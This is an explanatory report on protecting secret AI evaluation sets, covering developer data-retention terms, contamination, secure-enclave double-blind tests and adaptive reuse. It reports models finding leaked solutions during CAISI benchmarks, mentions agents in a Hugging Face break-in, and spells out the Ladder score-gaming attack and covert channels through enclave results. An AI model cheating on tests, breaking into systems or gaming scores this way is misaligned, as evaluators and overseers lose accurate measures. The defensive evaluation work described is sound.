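In the first year of ChatGPT, academic researchers exposed test data to OpenAI by running standard benchmarks on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 while the company could use some customers' text to improve its models. In *Leak, Cheat, Repeat*, Balloccu, Schmidtová and colleagues (2024) checked 255 papers that used these models against OpenAI's data policy. They found that the research had exposed about 4.7 million samples from 263 benchmarks.

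The count measures what OpenAI received, and nobody outside the company knows how much of it went into training. Many of the benchmarks were also on the public internet, so OpenAI could have collected them anyway. But Balloccu and colleagues identified a route that earlier work on contamination had neglected. If a developer trained on its users' conversations, unpublished test data could reach a model through the people testing it.

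Since 1 March 2023, OpenAI has not trained on data sent through its API unless the customer opts in, which removes much of the risk that test items sent this way will end up in training data. Anthropic likewise requires the customer's express permission, and Google does not use prompts from paying API customers to improve its products. The risk remains outside these paid channels. ConductAtlas' *Gemini API Terms of Service*, a machine-written summary of Google's terms, says Google may use prompts from the unpaid tier to improve its products. A custodian should therefore forbid its staff to try out items on free accounts, even for small experiments.

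### What the three companies promise in 2026

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google now make similar promises about training, but they differ on storage. OpenAI keeps its misuse logs for up to 30 days by default, or longer if the law requires it or the company needs them to prevent harm. Anthropic generally deletes API prompts and replies within 30 days. According to its developer documentation, conversation content is not stored by default for most models, but an evaluator would be wise to plan for up to 30 days of storage. Google keeps Gemini API prompts and replies for 55 days, according to its *Abuse monitoring*, last updated in April 2026.

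OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all offer zero data retention to approved customers. OpenAI customers can apply it to a whole organisation or to one project. Anthropic enables it for each organisation separately, so a new account at the same institute does not inherit it. Google approves it project by project. According to Google's *Zero data retention in the Gemini Developer API*, the company then removes the prompts, the replies and identifying details such as the account number before it writes the log. Google does not count its 24-hour in-memory cache as retention.

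"Zero" thus covers only what the company stores after replying, and the company defines which kinds of storage count. The text still passes through its machines in readable form.

The terms diverge for the strongest models. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists six models, all in its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 families, whose prompts and replies the company keeps for at least 30 days. Anthropic says it does this because some attacks become visible only across many requests, such as when an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden request in the hope that one will get through. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) quotes a risk report in which Anthropic called the rule essential, though it expected the rule to be unpopular and to put its business at risk.

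Anthropic has since relaxed the rule. It is introducing a system that lets customers keep the monitoring data in cloud storage they control, and in the meantime it offers some of them zero retention on the Fable models. The temporary offer covers "internal business applications", which may or may not include a government test. It does not extend to the Mythos models, which need Anthropic's express authorisation. This is a serious gap for regulators. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, but Mythos lacks some of the safeguards on cyber and biological topics, so an evaluator measuring what the model can do, rather than what its safeguards allow, would want Mythos.

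Using a model through a cloud company doesn't avoid the requirement. AWS's *Data retention* describes a mode in which Amazon's cloud business stores nothing and shares nothing with the model's developer, but Fable 5 and Mythos 5 don't run in that mode. Customers must instead choose one that AWS calls provider data sharing. Anthropic describes the retained data as staying within AWS, so an evaluator would need to confirm with both companies who can read it. Google Cloud's *Abuse monitoring* provides for logging every prompt and reply for up to 30 days if the model counts as "Advanced AI".

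OpenAI has tried to detect the same attacks without reading the content. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes Private Safety Processing, in which automated systems look for patterns across related conversations while the text stays in storage the customer controls. OpenAI learns only the category and severity of an alert, while the customer sees the full alert and can decide whether to share the text. This would suit a custodian, which would hold the only lasting copy of its questions. However, OpenAI would still learn that an account had set off, say, a series of alerts about biology, and the arrangement depends on OpenAI's software working as described.

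| | OpenAI API | Anthropic API | Google's Gemini API |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on prompts | Only if the customer opts in | Only with express permission | Not on the paid tier, except for models that enforce usage policy |
| Default storage | Up to 30 days | Up to 30 days | 55 days |
| Zero retention | By approval, for an organisation or project | On request, for each organisation | By approval, for each project |
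| Strongest models | Exceptions for individual customers, with written notice | At least 30 days, with temporary relief for some Fable customers | Some "Advanced AI" on Google Cloud may not qualify |
| Flagged text under zero retention | Not kept, unless an exception applies | Up to 2 years | Removed before logging; no separate exception stated |

These are standard terms, and a government institute can negotiate its own. Either way, the contract has to specify which models, features and accounts it covers, because the exceptions depend on all three.

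### Whether safety tests trigger the exceptions

A test of dangerous capabilities consists largely of questions that misuse classifiers are built to catch. If Anthropic's automated systems flag a session, the company may keep the prompts and replies for up to two years and the classifier's scores for up to seven, even for a customer with zero retention. The published terms make no exception for safety evaluators. None of the three companies publishes how often such tests set off its classifiers, but a realistic question about making a pathogen more transmissible would very probably do so.

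The exception therefore works against the custodian, because hazardous chemistry questions, which should stay secret longest, may remain on the server for two years, while harmless ones are deleted after the reply. Flagged questions are also easier to find, because they are separated from the rest and stored under a known evaluator's account.

Monitoring across requests increases this exposure. An evaluator trying to find a model's full ability words the same question in many ways. To a system looking for attackers, this resembles the behaviour that Anthropic cites as its reason for retention. Testers can't easily avoid the resemblance, because they are trying to find out whether such an attack would succeed.

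OpenAI normally doesn't log flagged content from customers with zero retention, except images that may show child sexual abuse. But it reserves the right to withdraw zero retention from particular customers on particular models if it needs to investigate or prevent severe risks. It must notify them in writing first, and may then store flagged text and have staff read it. An institute that sends hundreds of questions about weapons could look like such a risk, though the notice would give it time to stop the test.

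Google's terms vary with the product and the contract. Authorised employees may read flagged prompts on the Gemini API if the customer doesn't have zero retention. Google Cloud's terms allow human review of flagged text on a version of Gemini 4 Argon that has looser restrictions on cyber work. Customers that have signed a Google Cloud Master Agreement are exempt from this review by default, so a public body could avoid it by signing one through ordinary procurement.

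The Gemini API terms create another risk for tests of safeguards because they let Google use its misuse logs to train the models that enforce its policies. Suppose an evaluator sends 200 harmful requests to see how many the system blocks, and Google later trains its classifier on the ones that got through. On the next test, the classifier will block more of the same 200. The score will rise even if the system is no better at stopping new harmful requests, and the main model's training data will contain none of the test items.

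When evaluators test a version of a model with its safeguards switched off, they should ask exactly what the developer has switched off. A classifier can stop blocking replies but still flag them in the background, so their agreement with the developer needs to cover detection and storage as well as blocking.

### Counting the exposures

An evaluator who runs a 500-item test on three models, sampling each item 10 times per model, sends 500 × 10 × 3 = 15,000 prompts. If three different companies built the models, each company receives all 500 questions ten times.

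The repeats do not reveal new questions, but each one is another chance for a copy to survive. Let *q* be the chance that the developer keeps a given transmission, because of a flag or a wrong setting. If these chances are independent, the developer keeps an item at least once in *n* transmissions with probability

1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*.

With *q* at 1% and *n* at 10, this comes to 9.6%, or about 48 of the 500 items at each company. Over all 30 transmissions it rises to 26%, so about 130 items survive at one or more companies. The true numbers would probably be lower for the same *q*, because a classifier tends to classify the same question the same way each time. Still, a small failure rate can expose a large part of the set, and sampling each item ten times for statistical precision increases that exposure.

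Longer tasks produce many more requests. The evaluator's software normally resends the conversation so far at every step, because features that store it on the server tnot to be covered by zero retention. If each of the 15,000 runs took 50 steps, they would produce 750,000 requests. Using a commercial model as the scorer would add at least 15,000 more, each containing the rubric.

Public leaderboards face this problem continuously because they test each new model as it appears. *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026) describes a language benchmark with private items, run on 53 models in 82 configurations. Models judge whether sentences in 30 languages are grammatical, and translate English sentences into another language and back. Judge models from three providers then compare the original English with the result, so scoring exposes that text again. Burkert and colleagues publish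 only illustrative examples, but the companies that host the models still receive the real items with every test. A low-stakes leaderboard can reasonably accept this exposure, but a regulator whose result might delay a release would have more trouble defending it.

ARC Prize, the foundation behind ARC-AGI, limits the damage from leaks by keeping separate test sets. It runs commercial models on its semi-private puzzles and reserves the fully private ones for a contest in which organisers run entrants' programs offline. The private puzzles therefore cannot leak through a company's API, but the scores of the leading commercial models always come from the semi-private set, which is more exposed.

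Even a careful evaluator cannot prove that its items have stayed secret. *Harness or Model?* used tasks newer than the documented training data of every model in the study, with planted marker strings as a further precaution. The researchers still claimed only what documented dates and private origins could establish, since the tasks might have leaked through other channels. A regulator should report its results with a similar limit, and could record which company received each item, when, and under what terms. If a score later looked suspicious, this record would show which items to compare.

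### Answers that reach the model during the test

A model can also find an answer while the test is running, even if it never saw the item in training. Many models can search the web and run programs, and evaluators often allow this because real users do. In *Search-Time Data Contamination*, a Scale AI study, Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025) examined what search-enabled models found while answering three public benchmarks: Humanity's Last Exam, SimpleQA and GPQA. On about 3% of the questions, the models found a copy of the dataset, with the correct answers, on Hugging Face. Some models' reasoning mentioned finding the question and its answer.

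When the researchers blocked Hugging Face, accuracy on this subset fell by about 15%. If that means percentage points, the effect on a whole benchmark is less than half a point. That is unlikely to change whether a model passes a threshold, although Han and colleagues note that one point can change the ranking on Humanity's Last Exam. Blocking Hugging Face was only a partial remedy, as further experiments suggested that the site was not the only source.

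A model cannot find a secret set's answers on Hugging Face as long as the set stays unpublished, but the model's searches can leak the questions. A model looking for help will put parts of a question into its queries, which go to a search company and sometimes to the websites the model visits. On the Gemini API, Google stores the prompt and the reply for 30 days whenever a customer uses its search feature, and the customer cannot turn this off. A custodian that needs to test search ability would do better to use items it is willing to have leaked.

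The American institute CAISI has found similar problems in its own tests. In late 2025, it used the term "solution contamination" for cases where a model solves a task with information it was not supposed to have. Its staff built a tool that used a language model to search old test transcripts for signs of this, then checked the successful cases by hand. On Cybench, a set of 40 public hacking challenges, they found that GPT-5 had solved a challenge with a solution from the internet three times and o3 had done so once. On SWE-bench Verified, which asks models to repair real faults in software, o3 twice looked up a later version of the code that already contained the repair.

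These numbers are small, and CAISI considered successful cheating relatively rare on most of its benchmarks, though attempts were much more common. The tool could also have missed cases, so the counts are a minimum. In both tests, the models that succeeded were the more capable ones of the time, which gives some reason to expect more successful cheating as models improve.

In the finding most relevant to secret tests, CAISI discovered that somebody had accidentally left the solution to a Cybench challenge in a configuration file, and that models had found it there without using the internet. An evaluator can make this mistake with a private task as easily as with a public one. Secrecy may make it harder to catch, because fewer people inspect the files. An evaluator could catch a plain copy of the answer by searching every file the model can reach before the first run.

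Tasks built from real events carry a related risk even if their text is secret. A custodian might base a private item on a real software fault, remove the names and keep the item offline, but the repair is still public, and a model that recognises the program can look it up. CAISI had allowed internet access on SWE-bench Verified so that models could install the software they needed. An evaluator can supply that software from a local copy instead, though this takes some preparation and makes the test less realistic. In the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026, OpenAI's agents went well beyond looking things up.

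## Testing a model without showing its developer the questions

During a test, the model and the questions are on the same machine, and whoever controls that machine can copy both. For a closed model, the developer normally controls it. To keep the questions from the developer, the developer and evaluator can move the model to the evaluator, seal off a machine at the developer's site, entrust the model and questions to a third party, or use hardware whose owner can't see what it is processing. Such hardware allows a *double-blind evaluation*, in which the developer cannot see the questions and the evaluator cannot see the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. Google DeepMind and several partners announced the first such test of a proprietary model in August 2026.

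### Moving the model, sealing the machine or finding a go-between

An evaluator that holds the weights can run any test on its own hardware without sending the developer anything. But giving an evaluator the weights means giving it a copy of the product. Bucknall and colleagues put the cost of training a leading model at tens of millions of dollars in 2025, and governments also worry about rivals stealing one. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) write in *Double Blind Evals* that some evaluators get direct access to weights, for example to study the activity inside a network, but that these mostly have close ties to the developer. They know of no outside evaluator that has received an unencrypted copy of a frontier model simply to keep a benchmark secret. A developer that volunteers a closed model for NIST's AITE programme accepts something close to this, since NIST runs the models itself.

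A law could compel developers to hand over their models' weights to the authority. Bucknall and colleagues warn that a badly drafted requirement could seriously weaken the security of the models. The authority would hold the most valuable files of several competing companies and have to guard them at least as well as the companies do.

With on-site testing, the weights stay in the developer's building and the evaluator brings the questions to a machine with no network connection. This protects the questions only if the evaluator controls the machine. The evaluator would have to install the software itself, watch the machine during the run and remove or destroy the disks afterwards. Otherwise the developer can read the questions as easily as if they were sent through its API. Bucknall and colleagues reviewed several proposals for giving auditors deeper access to models on the developer's own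 servers, and found that almost all protect only the developer. One requires the developer to read and approve all the auditor's code. On-site testing is also slow, because staff have to travel and the developer has to set aside enough hardware for a large model. It could suit a small set of very hazardous questions that the evaluator uses once a year.

A neutral intermediary could hold the model and the questions, run the test and tell each side only what it needs to know. This takes no new technology, but the developer has to give up some control, and both sides have to agree on an intermediary they trust. The intermediary also becomes an attractive target for thieves because it holds both the model and the questions.

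Cryptographers have other tools for computing on private data. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems* (2025) lists secure multi-party computation, in which several parties compute a joint result without pooling their inputs, and zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true without revealing why. These methods need less trust in hardware but are still far too slow for routine tests of the largest models. When Bucknall and colleagues wrote, they knew of no work that used cryptography to prove that a developer was not logging an evaluator's questions.

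| Route | Who could copy the questions | Who could copy the weights | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights go to the evaluator | Evaluator | Evaluator and developer | Developers refuse |
| Sealed machine at the developer's site | Developer, if the seal fails | Developer | Slow, and hard to police |
| Trusted third party | Third party and evaluator | Third party and developer | Agreeing on one, and securing it |
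| Secure enclave | Evaluator, unless the enclave fails | Developer, unless the enclave fails | Checking the hardware and software |

### How a secure enclave works

A *secure enclave* is a processor environment that encrypts its memory so that the machine's owner cannot read what runs inside. Chip makers built enclaves for customers of cloud companies, which rent out computers. A dishonest cloud company could read a customer's data, or run a different program from the one the customer sent and return false results. Trask and colleagues explain how the hardware guards against both.

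The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip. The chip derives a private key from them and uses it to sign messages, and the manufacturer publishes certificates that let anyone check that a signature came from a genuine chip. When an enclave starts, the chip creates a temporary key and uses it to encrypt everything the enclave holds in memory. It destroys the key when the enclave stops. Software inside the enclave encrypts whatever it writes to disk, so a technician who pulled out the memory or the hard drive would find only scrambled data.

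Encryption is of little use if the program inside the enclave sends the questions to the developer, so both sides need to know exactly what software is running. In a step called *measurement*, as each layer loads, from the firmware through the operating system to the test program, the previous layer computes a hash of it, a short string that changes if anyone alters a single bit. The chip signs a report containing all the hashes. Outsiders can use this signed report, called an *attestation*, to check which software the enclave is running. Before sending any files, each party checks the signature, compares the hashes with those it expects, and confirms that the report includes a random number it has just supplied, which rules out an old report. The report also contains a new public key, so each party can encrypt its files for that particular enclave.

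A hash identifies a program but does not reveal what it does. To learn that, outsiders need the source code and a *reproducible build*, a way of compiling the code that always yields the same file, bit for bit. Anyone can then rebuild the program and compare hashes, and one honest person who publishes a mismatch can expose a substituted program. The innermost firmware is closed source, so everyone has to trust Intel or AMD. Trask and colleagues argue that this is tolerable because the firmware is the same for every customer and a host cannot load a special version to spy on one of them.

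Unlike an ordinary cloud customer, the developer and the evaluator in a model test must each guard against the other's code. The developer's inference code, which turns the weights into answers, could copy the questions out of the enclave, and the evaluator's code could copy out the weights. Each side could read all of the other's code, but the code may contain trade secrets. Trask and colleagues note that even secret code consists of small standard operations, such as adding two arrays of numbers, which are public and cannot send data anywhere. They therefore let each side black out parts of its code if a checking program confirms that those parts call only operations on an approved list.

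OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software, built an open-source program called PySyft to manage the process. A test then runs as follows:

1. The developer prepares its weights and inference code, and the evaluator prepares its questions and test code.
2. One of them rents and starts the enclave. This gives it a single privilege, the ability to switch the enclave off.
3. Both request the signed report and check it.
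4. If their programs have to fit together closely, each uploads a mock model or mock questions for the other to practise on.
5. Each uploads its real assets over an encrypted connection, along with its code.
6. Each reviews the other's code and approves it. The enclave runs nothing until both have done so.
7. The enclave runs the test and sends the result to whichever party or parties they chose beforehand. It then shuts down, and the memory key is gone.

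A developer that hosts the enclave cannot see how its model is doing on the test, but it could switch the enclave off if it expected a bad result. The evaluator might not be able to tell this from a technical fault, so it would do better to host the enclave itself or to treat an unexplained stop as a failed test.

### From five rows of data to a Google model

OpenMined first tried this in 2024 with the UK AI Security Institute (then called the AI Safety Institute) and Anthropic. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, reports that the trial used GPT-2, an old model with public weights, in place of Anthropic's models and five rows of a public biology dataset called CAMEL-bio in place of the institute's questions, so neither side risked anything valuable. The partners ran the test on an Nvidia H100, a processor widely used for large models, in Microsoft's cloud.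 The evaluator could see the model's full architecture, which few companies would accept for a commercial model.

Agreeing on the test, approving it and running it took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, with everyone on the same call. Moving the files, running the model and returning the results took 1 minute and 11 seconds of this, about 4%. People spent the rest agreeing on the test and approving it. The pilot used only five rows, too few to show how fast an enclave would handle a real test.

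Both sides in the 2026 pilot used assets they had reason to protect. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) announced the pilot for Google DeepMind on 27 August in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, and *Double Blind Evals* gives the technical details. The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small, inexpensive Google model that had been on the market for about a year. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* describes two evaluations. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) ran the first. It is a nonprofit that wants outside auditing of all leading AI developers, as its founder, Brundage, explains in *The Launch of AVERI*. Singapore's AI safety institute ran the second, using its own private prompts designed to draw out content that would be harmful in Singapore.

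AVERI took its prompts from the reserve set of AILuminate, the MLCommons safety benchmark, so no model had processed them before. They covered chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive hazards, as well as cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. The data providers who wrote them had signed strict non-disclosure terms, and MLCommons had not shared the prompts widely even within its working groups.

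The enclave ran on one rented machine in Google's cloud, with an Intel processor that encrypts its memory and one H100 GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory. Google sent the model's weights into the enclave and ran the model with its usual serving software. AVERI encrypted the prompts and decrypted the model's replies, and its own staff judged them. Google saw neither the prompts nor the replies, and AVERI did not see the weights.

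Google DeepMind, OpenMined and the technical report all leave out the scores. Trask and colleagues do not state how many prompts AVERI used or how long the run took. They put the extra computing load at less than 5%, but this figure comes from a 2023 Nvidia article and they did not measure the load in the pilot. The evidence therefore shows that the organisations could agree on a double-blind test and complete it, but not how well the model did or whether the results matched those of an ordinary API test on the same prompts. That comparison would have helped to check that the enclave had not changed the model's behaviour.

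All the accounts come from participants, and the technical report's lead author is affiliated with both Google and OpenMined. None of the accounts describes an independent team trying to extract the prompts or the weights. That would be a sensible next experiment, because a successful run shows that the software works but not that it can protect the prompts and weights from a determined attacker.

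The US government is interested but has not gone as far. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026) announced a research agreement on 27 March, under which CAISI and OpenMined will use PySyft and its successors to study evaluations where the model, data or benchmark must stay confidential, including for national security reasons. The work will inform voluntary standards. The only example NIST gives of what it wants to measure is AI's effect on work and productivity, so the agreement does not commit CAISI to running its dangerous-capability tests in enclaves.

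### How far AVERI still had to trust Google

Trask and colleagues state three limits of the pilot. First, running Gemini using only open-source operations would have required an engineering effort that the team considered too large for the project. Some proprietary code therefore went into the enclave, and AVERI knowingly accepted that it could not inspect this code or check it against the approved list.

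Google's services also signed and verified the attestation report. An evaluator normally uses attestation to avoid relying on the host's word about what is running, but here the assurance came from the host's own service. Although Google publishes the operating system's source code and the expected hashes, outsiders cannot reproduce individual builds because the input includes Google's private signing keys. External reviewers have validated the build process, which provides some reassurance, but an evaluator cannot repeat that check.

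These limits reinforce one another because Google had several roles. Trask and colleagues say that a cloud company and a chip maker could break the enclave's basic guarantee only by colluding, and they assume that the two have little reason to do so. In the AVERI pilot, the cloud company belonged to the same corporate group as the developer, and AVERI wanted to hide its prompts from that developer. Google had also written part of the software inside the enclave and ran the service that checked it. The 2024 pilot was better in this respect because Microsoft supplied the machine, Microsoft and Nvidia verified it, and neither company was testing or being tested.

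None of this suggests that Google read the prompts. Its staff would have had to tamper with a system that several outside organisations were watching, for the sake of some questions about an old model. The enclave also protects better than a promise of zero data retention against accidents, such as a log that somebody forgot to switch off. But a developer would have much more to gain from cheating on a test that could delay a valuable release. For such a test, a regulator should insist on a cloud company unrelated to the developer and on an attestation service that the regulator runs or chooses.

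### Attacks, size and leaks through the results

Researchers have broken enclaves many times. Older attacks inferred secrets from side effects such as timing, or disturbed a chip so that it made errors that exposed secrets. Attacks published in 2025 and 2026 worked on the kinds of server processor that these tests rely on. Some require physical access, and researchers have recovered attestation keys by, for example, putting a small device between the processor and its memory. With such a key, an attacker could make an ordinary computer pass all the evaluator's checks for an enclave. The evaluator would then send its questions to a machine whose owner could read them.

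Chip makers can fix some flaws with new firmware, and an evaluator can refuse to use a machine running an older version. But chip makers generally do not promise protection against someone who can open the server. This is another reason to keep the enclave out of the developer's data centre, where the developer's staff could open the server.

Model size is a more immediate obstacle. An H100 of the kind used in the pilot has 80 gigabytes of memory. At one byte per parameter, the weights of a trillion-parameter model take up 1,000 gigabytes, so they alone would need at least 13 H100s. Trask and colleagues expect tests of frontier models to need clusters of machines with encrypted connections between them, but they have not yet built such a cluster. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues warned in 2024 that the timing of messages between a cluster's processors could reveal proprietary information about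 the model. Tinfoil (2026), a company that sells enclave services and so has an interest in the subject, says that even the size of the weights can be sensitive. An evaluator that rented the machines would learn roughly how much memory the model needed.

An enclave also cannot protect information that the parties have agreed to release. The model's replies usually repeat part of the question, so a developer that receives them has in effect seen much of the test. A developer that receives only the total score learns far less. For a test of 500 items marked right or wrong, the total can take 501 values, so it carries at most log₂ 501 ≈ 9 bits of information. A list of which items the model got right carries up to 500 bits. If the developer had hidden code in the enclave to encode a message in the pattern of right and wrong answers, 500 bits would be enough for about 60 characters of ordinary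 text, or one short question at most.

In the pilot, Google received none of the model's replies, which was the safest way to protect the prompts but gave Google little to work with. A developer that learns only that its model failed 12% of the cyber prompts does not know what to fix or whether the failures were real. An evaluator can write a few new examples of each kind of failure for the developer and keep the original prompts secret.

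### Which model is in the enclave?

The evaluator cannot see the weights, so it cannot directly check whether the developer has loaded the model it sells. Bucknall and colleagues note that developers have an incentive to swap versions, because the version that does best in a safety test may not be the one that customers like most. They suggest giving each version an identifier that reveals nothing about its design, and eventually using a cryptographic proof that the tested and released versions match. An enclave could provide part of that proof by including a hash of the weights in its report. The developer would then have to prove that its public service uses weights with the same hash, which is difficult unless that service also runs in enclaves. Until such proof is available, an evaluator could send a few hundred disposable questions to the tested model and the public one and compare the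 answers, though a developer trying to hide a small change might pass this check.

Testing the right weights still doesn't test the whole product, because customers use a model together with filters that block some requests, hidden instructions from the developer, and tools such as web search. This matters less for a test of dangerous capabilities, because evaluators often want the model without its safeguards. But AILuminate measures whether a chatbot responds safely, which for an ordinary user depends partly on the filters. Trask and colleagues mention no filters or tools in their setup, so the pilot's results may not reflect what a customer would have experienced.

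Developers could also put the filters and tools into the enclave, but each addition gives the evaluator more code to check and makes the results harder to interpret. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Anka Reuel, who researches AI evaluation at Stanford, said that moving from a model to a system, and then to several agents working together, introduces "a lot more sources of variance".

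Isaac and colleagues expect double-blind testing to be particularly valuable for cybersecurity and for government bodies. Cyber tests are among the harder tests to move into an enclave, because the model needs something to attack. For a task like "The Last Ones", the whole simulated network would also have to sit inside the protected environment, or its contents would pass through machines that the developer might control. Trask and colleagues speculate that an enclave could help here by halting automatically if a model tampered with its own test environment, because the hash would no longer match. But the system they describe measures software as it loads, so the enclave would have to keep measuring during the run to catch a change made halfway through a test.

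### Is mutual privacy necessary?

Bucknall and colleagues argue that outside evaluation works only if it protects the secrets of both sides, and that existing methods neglect the evaluator's. Their condition for a mutual problem, that each side requires something the other wants to hide, can be written with sets. If *P*₁ and *P*₂ are what the developer and the evaluator want to keep private, and *R*₁ and *R*₂ are what each requires from the other, the condition is

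*P*₁ ∩ *R*₂ ≠ ∅ and *P*₂ ∩ *R*₁ ≠ ∅.

An enclave does not remove these overlaps, but it helps when one party needs only an answer about the other's secrets, not the secrets themselves. An evaluator can get a score without seeing the weights. A developer can check that the evaluator will keep to the agreed limits by approving the test code in advance instead of monitoring the traffic. The two could also measure contamination by loading the training data and the test items into an enclave that reports only how many items appear in both, which would give the evaluator a direct estimate of the memorised share of a test. However, the developer could still leave out incriminating data, and searching a whole training set would be a far larger job than the pilot.

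It helps much less when evaluators do not yet know what they are looking for. Bucknall and colleagues observe that checking whether a dataset contains a particular text could reveal a copyright violation but would probably not be enough for an open-ended search for harmful material. The same is true of investigating why a model behaved strangely. Such work needs people who can explore and revise what they are looking for, and embedded evaluators are better placed to do it.

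"Essential" is also too strong a word for testing as a whole. The AI Security Institute has learned a good deal about dozens of models without hiding its questions from the developers' servers in this way. Mutual privacy becomes much more important when a bad score has serious consequences, when new items are expensive, or when the items are dangerous. Hazardous biology questions meet the last two conditions and are often plain text, so a regulator could reasonably move them into enclaves first. Doing so would also keep them out of misuse logs, where a developer might otherwise store them for years.

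Double-blind testing strengthens the objection that outsiders cannot check a secret test, since even the developer can no longer point out a bad question. Bucknall and colleagues find the case for openness compelling but think openness can be partial. An official body could accredit evaluators, and evaluators could publish more about tests in less sensitive fields. Accreditation would show that an evaluator is generally competent, but somebody would still have to check the questions it used.

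Developers can also refuse to take part while testing is voluntary, and privacy technology gives an evaluator no power to compel them. Enclaves may weaken one excuse for refusing, because a government could require a confidential test without demanding the model's weights. Any such requirement should specify who supplies the machine and who verifies it, since Google did both in the 2026 pilot.

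## How fast a hidden test set loses value

Even if an enclave keeps the questions from a developer, the test set still loses value for three reasons. First, items become known, and models train on them. Second, each reported score reveals a little about the answer key, so a developer that collects many scores can fit its model to a test it has never read. Third, models improve until they all score near the top, and the test no longer separates a strong model from a stronger one. Secrecy slows the first process, does less to limit the second, and has no effect on the third.

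### Items that enter the training data

The damage from a leak depends on how often a model meets the items in training. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) measured this by training small language models from scratch, with 34 million to 344 million parameters. They added up to 3,162 copies of MATH to the training text. MATH is a public test of 5,000 competition problems that require a written solution instead of a choice from a list. The researchers trained a separate model for each combination of size and number of copies, so they could trace differences in score to the copies.

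With 10 copies or fewer, the models did about as badly as models that had never seen the test. At around 100 copies, their scores jumped almost to the maximum. Scores fell back to practically zero when the researchers reworded the problems or changed only the numbers, so the models had not learned any mathematics.

Ten copies are not necessarily harmless. These models were far too small to solve the problems without having seen them, and Schaeffer and colleagues warn that the thresholds may differ in larger models. They also used a finer measure than the score, based on how much probability a model gives to the correct solution. On this measure, even a single copy made a difference, and larger models gained more than smaller ones from the same number of copies. So a model can retain something from a single copy before its score changes.

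The number of copies also has to be judged against the size of the training text. For the largest model in the study, 100 copies made up about 2% of the training text. Frontier developers train on trillions of tokens, so one log of a 500-item test would be a tiny fraction of the total. But they usually finish with much smaller, selected datasets, where the same log would make up a far larger share. Schaeffer and colleagues also found that further training on fresh text diluted the contamination, so the effect of an early leak may partly wear off.

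Their results suggest that evaluators could easily check for memorisation by raising a model's temperature, the setting that controls how randomly it chooses each word. Raising it from 0 to 1 roughly halved the scores of lightly contaminated models but cut those of heavily contaminated ones by a factor of up to 40, because one wrong word can stop a model from reproducing a memorised solution. An evaluator who saw such a steep drop would have reason to suspect a leak, although the evidence so far comes from very small models.

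For models in actual use, researchers mostly have to compare scores on old and new items. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (Al-Lawati, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which researchers wrote a private counterpart to GSM8K, a public test of school mathematics. Some popular models, such as those of the Mistral family, were up to 13% less accurate on the private version. If that means 13 percentage points, a model that solves half of all new items would show this gap after memorising about a quarter of the public ones.

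Al-Lawati and colleagues propose publishing tests in a form that models can answer but not learn from. The custodian would release the intermediate numbers that a model computes from a question, rather than the question itself. These numbers are enough to generate a reply but not to run ordinary training. The method only works if nobody can turn the numbers back into text. Someone who has the model may be able to do that, as with the caches on developers' servers, so a custodian should not yet use this method for hazardous items.

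A leak can also pass from one model to another through distillation, a common technique in which developers train a "student" model to imitate a "teacher". Mansurov, Sakip and Aji (2025), in *Data Laundering*, trained a teacher on the test questions of GPQA, a set of hard science questions with four answer options. They then trained a student on a separate set of medical exam questions, using the teacher's outputs as a guide. The student scored 73.9% on GPQA without ever training on it. The same kind of model without a contaminated teacher scored 25.8%, about what guessing would give.

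That student was a two-layer version of BERT, an old design that could not have achieved such a score by reasoning. Two newer Llama students, with one and three billion parameters, reached only 36% and 39%. The larger one roughly matched a clean Llama model with 70 billion parameters, but the main results include no clean models of the students' own sizes. The method also relied on the teacher's numerical scores for each answer option, which a developer has for its own models but an outside customer may not.

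Even so, the experiment undermines the common reassurance that a new model's training data contain no test items. A developer could say this truthfully, and a search of the data would confirm it, even though an older model had passed on the answers. If a regulator learns that one model was trained on a test item, it should treat that item as compromised for every later model from that developer.

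### What repeated scores give away

*Adaptive reuse* means testing repeatedly on the same set and using earlier scores to guide later submissions. It can spoil a test even if every item stays secret. A useful comparison is a developer that chooses all its submissions before it sees any score.

A test contains only a sample of the questions an evaluator could ask, so a model's score differs somewhat from its true success rate by chance. The more models a developer submits, the likelier it is that one of them gets lucky. But the largest error grows slowly. For *k* submissions to a test of *n* items, there is at least a 95% chance that no score is off by more than

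√(ln(40*k*) / (2*n*)).

With 1,000 items, the margin of error is 4.3 percentage points for one submission, 6.4 for 100 and 8.0 for 10,000. Apart from constants, it grows like √(ln *k* / *n*), where *k* is the number of submissions and *n* is the number of items.

This bound fails once the developer uses earlier scores to choose later submissions. The error can then grow like √(*k*/*n*), which is much faster. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, demonstrate it with an attack that requires no knowledge of the subject. A slightly modified version for 1,000 yes/no items works like this:

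1. Submit 100 answer sheets filled in at random. Each scores about 50%, typically give or take 1.6 points.
2. Flip every answer on the sheets that scored below half, so that a sheet with 49% becomes one with 51%. The average is now about 51.3%.
3. For each item, choose the answer that most of the 100 sheets give.

Each sheet is now right on a given item with a probability of about 0.513 instead of 0.5, and the vote adds up these small advantages. The final sheet scores about 60%. As long as *k* is well below *n*, the expected score is roughly

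1/2 + (1/π)√(*k*/*n*).

On fresh items, the same sheet would score 50%. Blum and Hardt's original attack discards the low-scoring sheets. Flipping the answers on those sheets instead makes use of the information in all 100 sheets.

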